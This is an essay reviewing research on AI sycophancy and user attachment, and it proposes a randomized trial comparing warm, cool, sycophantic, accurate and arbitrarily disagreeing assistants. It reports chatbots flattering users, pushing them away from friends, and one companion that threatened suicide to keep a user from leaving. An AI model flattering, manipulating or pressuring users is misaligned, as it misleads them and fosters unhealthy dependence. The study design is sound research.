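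If a user says that she's useless and nobody will ever hire her, an honest assistant ought to disagree. Self-verification theory predicts that she would find this reply less convincing than one that agreed with her. Agreeing would be sycophantic because it would affirm her self-image, even though it wouldn't be flattery. She might become attached to an assistant that was dishonestly harsh about her, and developers who looked only for excessive praise wouldn't notice.

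### When disagreement looks like bias

These arguments all assume that users can recognise honest criticism, but the best-known experiments on this point suggest that users often mistake disagreement for bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which chatbots either validated or challenged participants' political views. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought that only the disagreeable ones were biased.

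Hedrih reports that the first experiment had 1,083 American participants, most of whom discussed gun control with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 for discussions of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The effects on opinion were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

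The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. Sycophantic chatbots made views more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when both supplied facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. This suggests that people can tolerate unwelcome facts fairly well as long as they still feel validated, which is encouraging for an assistant that challenges users warmly.

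However, the disagreeable chatbots were poor examples of honest critics. They had instructions to question whatever the participant believed, so they would have challenged both supporters and opponents of gun control. Participants were right to think these chatbots biased, but wrong to think the sycophantic ones unbiased.

Even an honest critic can look biased to someone who is confident in her own work. Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that her letter is good, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be the honest critic or a contrarian that criticises 80 percent of all drafts. The honest critic objects to 15 percent of good letters and 80 percent of bad ones, so she should expect it to object to hers about 21.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.8). After a single objection, she should lower the chance that the assistant is honest from 50 percent to 21 percent. If she had thought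 the letter equally likely to be good or bad, she should have lowered it only to 37 percent. People tend to be surer of their views on gun control than of their cover letters, so it is particularly hard for an assistant to earn a reputation for honesty by discussing politics.

Naveed and Fain ran a fairer test in this respect. They instructed their accuracy-first version to be respectful, avoid needless disagreement and change its position if the user gave it a good reason. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers, its final answer was still right 82 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the strongly flattering version. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first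 version lower than the ordinary model for both trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). They also found it less respectful than any of the other versions.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that honesty earns trust, but participants had no way to tell that the accuracy-first version was more honest. Policy questions have no answer key, and participants took no part in the factual test on which that version did so well. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the accuracy-first version may simply have sounded curt. Participants didn't trust either flattering version significantly more than the ordinary model, so flattering people more than assistants already do may not increase trust much.

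In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails they had written. They added an average of 15 words after feedback from the accuracy-first version and 7 after feedback from the mildly flattering one. The criticism evidently gave them something to act on, but the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI.

People can also find a critic useful without wanting to go back to it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. Those with the validating one liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as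 the validating one. This fits the earlier finding that people who chose a challenging assistant valued its objectivity.

People may say they want to be challenged when asked in general terms. Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 percent wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and correcting them. They may have wanted a balanced assistant, which is easier to like than one that opposes them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants described both a balanced chatbot and an agreeing one as friendly and knowledgeable, but complained that the opposing one was rigid and inconsistent.

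Flattery can backfire. Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot tended to view it less favourably, whereas excitement was associated with more favourable views. Trust can also fall sharply once people suspect an ulterior motive. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants whose interface exposed an AI's manipulative tactics rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't get the warnings (d = −0.84). Manipulation is worse than flattery, so this result only suggests how users might react if they discovered that an assistant was flattering them. An honest assistant has less to hide, but that advantage may take months to appear, and all the trials of disagreement described here ended after one or two short sessions.

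### Reliance that accuracy has earned

If users come to trust an honest assistant, much of the result will be ordinary reliance, which should fall if the assistant stops being right, while emotional dependence is affected by different factors.

| What happens | Reliance earned by accuracy | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes a serious mistake | The user checks it more on that subject | The user excuses the mistake and carries on |
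| A more accurate assistant appears | The user switches | The user stays, or switches and feels bereft |
| A well-informed friend disagrees with it | The user weighs both opinions | The user can't settle until the assistant has answered the friend |
| The site goes down for a day | The user waits or asks somebody else | The user feels unable to cope |

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that people kept using conversational AI despite its errors because they felt it let them do more. This can be sensible. A shopkeeper whose assistant drafts ten letters and botches one may still be better off than if she had written them all herself. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne defines over-reliance as blindly trusting an AI's output, which the shopkeeper isn't doing if she reads the letters before sending them.

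Reliance can still turn into dependence through steps that each look reasonable. Suppose a novelist's friends love every chapter she shows them. An assistant tells her that the middle of the book drags, and an agent later rejects it for the same reason. She's right to take the assistant's opinion of the next draft more seriously than her friends'. If her friends praise as freely as the flatterer does, their praise raises her belief that the draft is good from 50 percent to only 52 percent, while the assistant's raises it to 81 percent.

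So she stops showing her friends chapters. An honest assistant might make their kindness seem less valuable, much as a flattering one can make friends seem less understanding. But her friends were showing that they cared about her as well as giving her information about the novel, and using Bayes' rule to judge whether a draft is good doesn't account for that care.

Next she asks the assistant whether she should leave her husband. It has been right about two manuscripts, which is weak evidence that it judges fiction well and hardly any evidence that it can judge her marriage. People do seem to move from practical questions to personal ones like this. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found that some people used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

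The most worrying step is treating the assistant as the only honest voice in her life. When her sister says the marriage is worth saving, the novelist concludes that her sister is just being nice, like everyone else. She now discounts people because they disagree with the assistant, so she can no longer use their disagreement to notice when it's wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without outside feedback couldn't tell a reliable AI from one that was always wrong. She has cut off much of her own feedback, so she might not notice if an update made the assistant worse.

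Flattery can also isolate people and weaken their judgment. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who had seen people withdraw from friends because the chatbot kept telling them that those friends were the problem. *Characterizing the spiral*, on delusions associated with AI, suggests that feeling understood can by itself make people surrender their judgment, whatever the chatbot is validating. A reputation for honesty could make these effects harder to escape, because a user who has seen the assistant disagree with her feels sure that it isn't just saying what she wants to hear.

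She could depend on the assistant in this way without being fond of it, like the junior manager, or she could come to love it for being the one that told her the truth about her book. Either way, she would be safer if it were honest about the limits of its judgment as well as about her chapters. It could tell her that it has heard only her side of the marriage, and that her sister, who has known them both for twenty years, may have noticed things she left out.

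## Experiments that could separate honesty from attachment

The novelist may keep going back to her assistant because it was right about her book, or because it is kind, writes long replies and asks good questions. Watching her wouldn't reveal which of these matters. To find out what honesty contributes, researchers would have to change only how readily an assistant agrees with people, which is harder than it sounds.

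### What else changes when an assistant agrees less

In an experiment that varies honesty, warmth is the easiest thing to change by accident. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a model play users who pressed eight leading AI models for agreement over several messages. It scored sycophancy separately from validation failures, such as ignoring or distorting a feeling the user had mentioned. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but validation failures also rose in all eight, significantly in five. Sycophancy in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, while validation failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. A trial of those two versions would mostly compare the affirming assistant with the coldly challenging one.

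A more careful prompt, which kept the rules about maintaining a position under pressure but added an instruction to show proportionate warmth, avoided most of the damage. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9 percent, and its validation failures were no more common than before. The team tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result suggests that an assistant can be both warm and challenging.

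Length also varies with sycophancy. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, longer replies tended to score as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and up to 0.55 for one type of request. This may be because praise adds words, or because the graders gave longer replies higher sycophancy scores for their length alone. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which models trained for warmth were more sycophantic but wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877.

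A word limit is the obvious remedy, but it should apply only to the reply that the user sees, not to the model's reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no room to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed justified changes of mind.

Making an assistant disagree more can also make it less accurate. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used a steering vector to make a small Llama model disagree more. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89 percent. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14 percent. If users of such an assistant became less attached, its mistakes might be the cause.

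Researchers have paid less attention to follow-up questions and predictability. A challenging assistant may ask more questions, and people who answer them disclose more, which could by itself strengthen a bond. A sycophantic assistant is easier to predict because the user knows it will agree.

### The effect to estimate

Let Y(a, w, x) be how attached a participant would become to an assistant with agreement setting a, warmth w and other features x, such as length and the number of questions. The effect of honesty at a given level of warmth is

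Δ(w) = average of [Y(accurate, w, x) − Y(sycophantic, w, x)]

where w and x are the same for both assistants. A negative Δ means that honesty weakens attachment, and a positive one means that it strengthens it. Nobody can spend the same month with only one assistant and also with only the other, so researchers can't observe this difference for any individual. They can estimate the average by assigning people at random.

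The two assistants can't be equally accurate about everything, because an assistant that agrees with a false claim is wrong about that claim. They can still give the same facts about everything else. If the woman asks whether trains were running late on the night of the birthday dinner, both should give the same answer, even though only one then agrees that her sister has no respect for her.

Predictability is harder to equalise because an honest assistant's verdict has to depend on what the user says. An experiment can instead vary predictability deliberately.

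### Five assistants

The core design compares four assistants: warm and sycophantic, warm and accurate, cool and sycophantic, and cool and accurate. Sun and Wang used a similar two-by-two design for six-minute chats about self-driving cars, but their neutral assistants were also more formal. They acknowledge that this formality may explain some of the effect of a neutral manner.

To keep the verdict separate from the tone, researchers could use two models. The first, hidden from participants, would classify the user's judgment as sound or unsound. Accurate assistants would give that verdict, while sycophantic ones would agree with the user regardless. The second model would then write the reply in a warm or cool tone, at a fixed length and with exactly one question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested prompts that researchers could start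 from, including four grades of warmth and a version with explicit safeguards against sycophancy. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used would not be enough, because it raised sycophancy along with warmth.

The fifth assistant is warm and disagrees on a matched schedule, as often as the warm accurate assistant but at points unrelated to whether the user is right. Each of its users has a partner in the warm accurate group. If the partner's assistant objected to the second, fifth and ninth judgments, this one objects to its own user's second, fifth and ninth. Any prepared questions must come in a different random order for each person. Otherwise both partners would tend to make mistakes at the same points, where the hard questions fall, and the arbitrary objections would be right too often.

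Suppose each participant makes 60 judgments in a month and gets 20 of them wrong.

| | Warm accurate | Warm matched-schedule | Warm sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 mistaken judgments | 18 | about 7 | 0 |
| Objections to the 40 sound judgments | 4 | about 15 | 0 |
| Total objections | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 82 percent | 33 percent | none made |

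Now suppose the groups end the month with these average attachment scores out of 100, which are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Sycophantic | Accurate | Matched-schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 | 47 | 41 |
| Cool | 42 | 34 | not tested |

Honesty lowers attachment by 3 points when the assistant is warm and by 8 when it is cool. This 5-point difference is called the interaction, and it measures how much warmth reduces the effect of honesty.

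The matched-schedule group helps to explain the loss of 3 points. Attachment falls by 9 points between the sycophantic assistant and the matched one, which adds uninformative disagreement. It then recovers by 6 points with the accurate assistant, which disagrees just as often, but depending on whether the user is right. Without the matched assistant, the trial would show only a small loss and miss two larger effects that largely offset each other.

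The recovery could occur because an accurate assistant's objections are more informative, or because they are easier to predict. A sixth assistant that objected to every third judgment would be predictable but uninformative. Comparing it with the matched-schedule assistant would show whether unpredictability matters by itself.

### One participant's nine weeks

On her first day in the study, a nurse in the warm accurate group might say that a colleague hasn't answered her message about swapping shifts and is obviously avoiding her. The hidden model would rate the evidence as weak. The assistant would reply that silence is hard to take after a week of night shifts, but that she wrote to him on his day off, and ask whether he usually answers quickly.

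She then judges two prepared cases with known answers, such as which of two apologies the recipient accepted. She says how sure she is before and after hearing the assistant's opinion. She sees the right answers at the end of the session, because people in earlier experiments learned which AI to believe only when they saw the correct answers. She makes three judgments on each of 20 weekdays, for a total of 60.

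Her partner in the matched-schedule group tells his assistant that he owes his neighbour an apology for a loud party. He is right, but his assistant objects anyway because the nurse's assistant objected to her first judgment.

Each Friday they both answer questions about attachment. After four weeks they lose access for a week. For the next four weeks they can use the assistant as much or as little as they like, without pay. The researchers then announce that it is shutting down for good and offer a chance to say goodbye. A goodbye before the week without access would be false, because the assistant would be coming back, and people who suspected this might not bother to say it.

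### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for attachment predict different patterns across the five groups.

| If attachment depends mainly on | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | Both sycophantic assistants do best, and the accurate and matched-schedule ones do about equally badly |
| Warmth | All three warm assistants do best, and agreement makes little difference |
| Not feeling attacked | The cool accurate assistant does much worse than the other three in the core design |
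| Repair after disagreement | The warm accurate and matched-schedule assistants overtake the warm sycophantic one after several disagreements |
| Unpredictable reward | The matched-schedule assistant produces the most wanting, but not the most liking |
| Credible approval | The warm accurate assistant does best, and its lead grows as people see the right answers |
| Familiarity | Attachment rises by about the same amount in every group |

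Several of these could be true at once, so the results may not match any single row. The prediction about repair is the least certain, because a warm assistant may not handle disagreements well. Testing it properly would require a further random split between assistants that repair the strain while keeping their objection and assistants that give in.

### Measuring the benefits of honesty

An honest assistant should help people correct their mistakes. To measure this, researchers can count the wrong judgments that participants correct after hearing the assistant's opinion. They should subtract the sound judgments that participants abandon, because the matched-schedule assistant would probably prompt plenty of changes, many of them for the worse.

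Honesty should also improve calibration, meaning that people are right about as often as their confidence implies. One measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the participant's stated probability of being right and o is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. A participant who is 90 percent sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81, while one who is 60 percent sure of it scores 0.36. Lowering her confidence in every answer would not necessarily improve her score, because being 60 percent sure of a right answer scores 0.16, while being 90 percent sure of it scores 0.01.

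The third benefit is a greater willingness to repair conflicts. Cheng and colleagues asked people straight after a conversation how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Researchers would get more convincing evidence by asking the nurse two weeks later whether she spoke to her colleague and, with both people's permission, asking him how it went.

### Measuring attachment

No single measure of attachment is good enough, so the trial needs several with different weaknesses.

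| Measure | What it could mistake for attachment |
|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | Politeness, or sadness that a paid study is ending |
| Wanting that rises while liking falls | Small random changes in either |
| Belief that nobody else could help | A real shortage of other help |
| Choosing to spend unpaid time on a goodbye | Curiosity or good manners |
| Return during free use | Habit or usefulness |
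| Distress during a week without access | Inconvenience |

Researchers could use Kirk and colleagues' questions to measure separation distress and liking. Kirk and colleagues counted wishing to talk to the assistant between sessions as part of reliance, but their question about it would measure wanting better than sadness does. For the third measure, researchers could adapt the statements about seeing no alternatives from the Dutch care dependency questionnaire.

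Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, then tracked how much each group continued during four weeks of free use. The word games help control for habit, since people may return to almost anything they have done daily for three weeks. In the five-assistant trial, everyone has the same chance to form a habit, so a difference between groups would need another explanation, which could be usefulness. If people with the accurate assistant come back more but are no sadder about losing it, they are probably relying on it without being attached.

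The week without access can help separate attachment from dependence. Researchers could use a short daily message to ask participants whether they wanted to open the assistant, whom they talked to instead and whether they put anything off. Someone who missed the assistant but rang a friend instead would seem attached but not dependent. Postponing every email without missing the assistant would suggest dependence without attachment.

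If honesty had no effect on any of the six measures and the measures were independent, the trial would still have a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one significant result. The researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance. Separation distress is the best candidate because it is part of the definition of attachment and has already responded to an assistant's style.

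### Checking the assistants

Researchers also have to show in the trial itself, not only in a pilot, that the assistants behaved as intended. In Sun and Wang's pilot with 98 people, the complimentary assistants scored 0.70 points higher than the neutral ones for friendliness and praise, but the gap shrank to 0.16 in the main experiment.

Rehani and colleagues developed their Social Sycophancy Scale for this purpose. Its eight statements include that the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and that it showed excessive flattery. The team tested their statements on 877 people in three studies. The final scale was reliable in the last two, with internal consistencies of 0.86 and 0.83 out of 1. The gap between the flattering and challenging bots' scores narrowed from 2.32 standard deviations to 1.57 in the third study, which used new people and new conversations. One measure of how well the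 scale's three-part structure fitted the answers was slightly worse than the usual standard, apparently because two statements about disagreement meant nearly the same thing.

Language models can apply the scale too. Three of them rated 838 conversations, and their ratings of the two types of bot differed by 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations. Researchers could therefore use models to check every conversation in a long trial. They should check late replies as well as early ones, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

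The total score would be misleading because one of its three parts, excitement, probably rises with warmth. Researchers should use the uncritical agreement score to check the agreement setting and the excitement score to help check the warmth setting. Even then, showing that one has listened can be scored as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened. The rewritten versions scored higher on social sycophancy, mainly because they were more validating and positive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures agreement more narrowly, as the share of an assistant's points that support the user's initial leaning.

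The scale doesn't measure whether agreement is deserved, so the warm accurate assistant and the matched-schedule assistant should get about the same score for uncritical agreement. If they don't, the matching has failed. To confirm that the two differ, researchers would have to check how many of each assistant's objections were justified. Participants should also rate their own assistants, which Rehani and colleagues' volunteers did not do.

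### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and d is the difference in standard deviations. For d = 0.2, n is 392.

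An interaction needs more people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If honesty lowers attachment by 0.3 standard deviations with a cool assistant and by 0.1 with a warm one, the interaction is 0.2. Detecting it takes 784 people in each of the four groups, and detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes 3,136 per group.

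| Effect to detect | People per group | People in the whole comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.2 between two groups | 392 | 784 |
| Interaction of 0.2 in the two-by-two design | 784 | 3,136 |
| Interaction of 0.1 in the two-by-two design | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Sun and Wang planned for at least 128 people, enough to detect what statisticians conventionally call a medium interaction. In a two-by-two design, that means a contrast of one standard deviation. With the 224 people they ended up recruiting, they could reliably detect a contrast of about 0.75 standard deviations, which is still far larger than a plausible effect on attachment.

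Five groups of 784 make 3,920 people. That would also be enough to detect a difference of about 0.14 between the accurate and matched-schedule assistants. If 15.7 percent dropped out, as in the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,650 people. To test whether anxious people respond differently from others, they would need a large sample of both.

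Information collected before the trial can reduce the required sample sizes. If an earlier measure has a correlation of 0.5 with final attachment, adjusting for it removes a quarter of the variation (0.5²), and each group needs 588 people instead of 784. But people can't be attached to an assistant they haven't used, so the earlier measure has to be about something else, such as their usual chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about seeking advice from AI chatbots in general before their trial and from the assigned assistant during it, so they left the earlier answers out of their main analysis.

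### Why mediation analysis can't identify the cause

Even a large trial might show only that one assistant produces more attachment than another. Researchers often use mediation analysis to explain such a result. They estimate how much the assistant changes a feeling, such as being understood, and multiply that by how strongly the feeling is associated with attachment among people who used the same assistant. Random assignment makes only the first estimate trustworthy.

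Suppose a sycophantic assistant raises attachment by 3 points, only because arguing is tiring. It also makes people feel 10 points more understood, but this has no effect on attachment. Lonely participants feel more understood and also become more attached, so each extra point of feeling understood goes with 0.3 points of attachment. The analysis would multiply 10 by 0.3 and wrongly attribute all 3 points to feeling understood.

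Guingrich and Graziano's study had this problem. Their analysis suggested that a desire for social connection led people to see the chatbot as more human, and that seeing it this way increased its effect on their relationships. But the study didn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so people who already felt affected by it might instead have come to see it as more human.

Cause is even harder to establish in studies without random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year. Users who had more intense social relationships with the chatbots spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The chatbots may have displaced human company, but the team measured all three at the follow-up, so users who had become unhappy for another reason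 might instead have seen fewer people and talked to chatbots more.

A better test would directly change how understood participants feel, which is the suspected cause of attachment. For half of each group, the assistant could summarize what the participant said and check that it had understood before giving its verdict. If these participants felt more understood and became more attached, and the assistant agreed equally often in both halves, feeling understood would be a more credible cause. The summary might still affect attachment in other ways, such as by making the assistant seem more patient.

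### People who leave and people who choose

If people who hate arguing abandon the accurate assistant, groups that were comparable at the start no longer are. Dropout was similar across the assistants Ibrahim and colleagues tested, but they handled missing answers by assuming that people who left would have answered much like similar people who stayed. That assumption is riskier when people may leave because they dislike the assistant.

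The simplest way to limit missing data is to pay participants for completing the surveys even if they stop using the assistant. Researchers can then study quitting as a result. The main analysis should count all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even if they quit after two days.

Long studies lose many more participants. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,182 users and had 439 at the follow-up, of whom 108 had stopped using Character.AI. They adjusted statistically for who came back, but such an adjustment works only if researchers know enough about why people drop out.

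Letting people choose their assistant creates a similar problem. If the nurse picks the accurate assistant from a menu and becomes attached to it, her taste for frank opinions may explain both the choice and the attachment. But many real users can choose a style, and an experiment without any choice wouldn't reflect that. Researchers could let everyone try the assistants briefly, record which one each person prefers, and then assign the assistants at random. They could then estimate the effect of honesty separately for people who want it and people who don't. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before the trial what kind of assistant they would like, and their main results held when they accounted for the answers.

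### Protecting participants

Excluding lonely or anxious people would make the trial safer, but the results might not apply to those at greatest risk of dependence. A reasonable compromise is to begin with lower-risk adults and, if the first stage goes well, admit more vulnerable people with clinical support. People in crisis or at risk of suicide shouldn't take part at any stage.

At the rate Kirk and colleagues found, giving 784 people a warm assistant instead of a cold one would lead about 34 more of them to increasingly want the assistant while liking it less. Most cases would probably be mild, but the researchers should warn participants of the risk in advance.

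Assistants that disagree arbitrarily need strict limits. They may object for no reason to the wording of a thank-you note, but not to someone's plan to leave a violent partner or take prescribed medicine. Sycophantic assistants need the same limits, since they would approve of bad plans. When a conversation turns to health, safety or a major decision, every assistant should drop its assigned behaviour and give the best answer it can. Researchers should also tell participants at the start that some assistants agree too readily and others object at random. This warning may make people more suspicious, but every group would receive it.

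The goodbye and the week without access could also cause distress. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Some companions coaxed their users to keep talking, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The AI assistant in an experiment must never plead with participants, and its farewell should be short and friendly. Participants should be able to skip the week without access, and those who take part in it should be able to reach a human member of the team.

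The researchers should set stopping rules before the first conversation. Participants could leave at any time and keep the pay they had earned, and the team would contact anyone who reported serious distress. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, though participants used it only for technical problems. A committee independent of the researchers should compare the groups at fixed points and close any group in which serious harm is clearly more common. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, but stopping a group because of a false alarm about harm would lose only some data, so the committee should require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare an early success.

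At the end of the experiment, the researchers should tell each person which assistant they had. Users of the matched-schedule assistant need to know which objections were arbitrary, and users of a sycophantic assistant need a list of the mistakes it approved. One conversation may not be enough, because people tend to hold on to beliefs despite clear evidence against them, as Pulipaka and colleagues note. The researchers could contact participants again a month later to check whether the correction had lasted and whether anyone was still struggling without the assistant.

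### What developers could learn from a staged release

Companies that run assistants could answer some of these questions with far more people. A company could release a less sycophantic model to a random tenth of users first and compare them with users who don't have it yet. With 100,000 people in each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, far smaller than any academic trial could find.

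The comparison would be useful only if the two versions differed in little besides how much they agreed with users. A new model usually also brings new abilities and a new tone, so the company would do better to prepare two versions of the same model. It should also analyse new users separately, because they haven't just lost an assistant they knew.

Usage logs could show who came back, how soon, at what time of day and whether they asked for the old version, but not why they came back. The logs also could not show whether a fall in use was a success or a failure, because people who left might have switched to a more flattering assistant, made up with a family member or found that they no longer needed help.

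Short surveys of a random sample, including people who have stopped using the product, would fill part of that gap. Unplanned outages could help too, because they cut off attached and unattached users alike. The next day, a company could ask a sample of users how they felt and what they did instead. It could find that users of the more honest version were as sad as users of the other version, but that more of them had turned to a friend. Honesty would then seem to have changed how their attachment affected the rest of their lives more than how strong it was.
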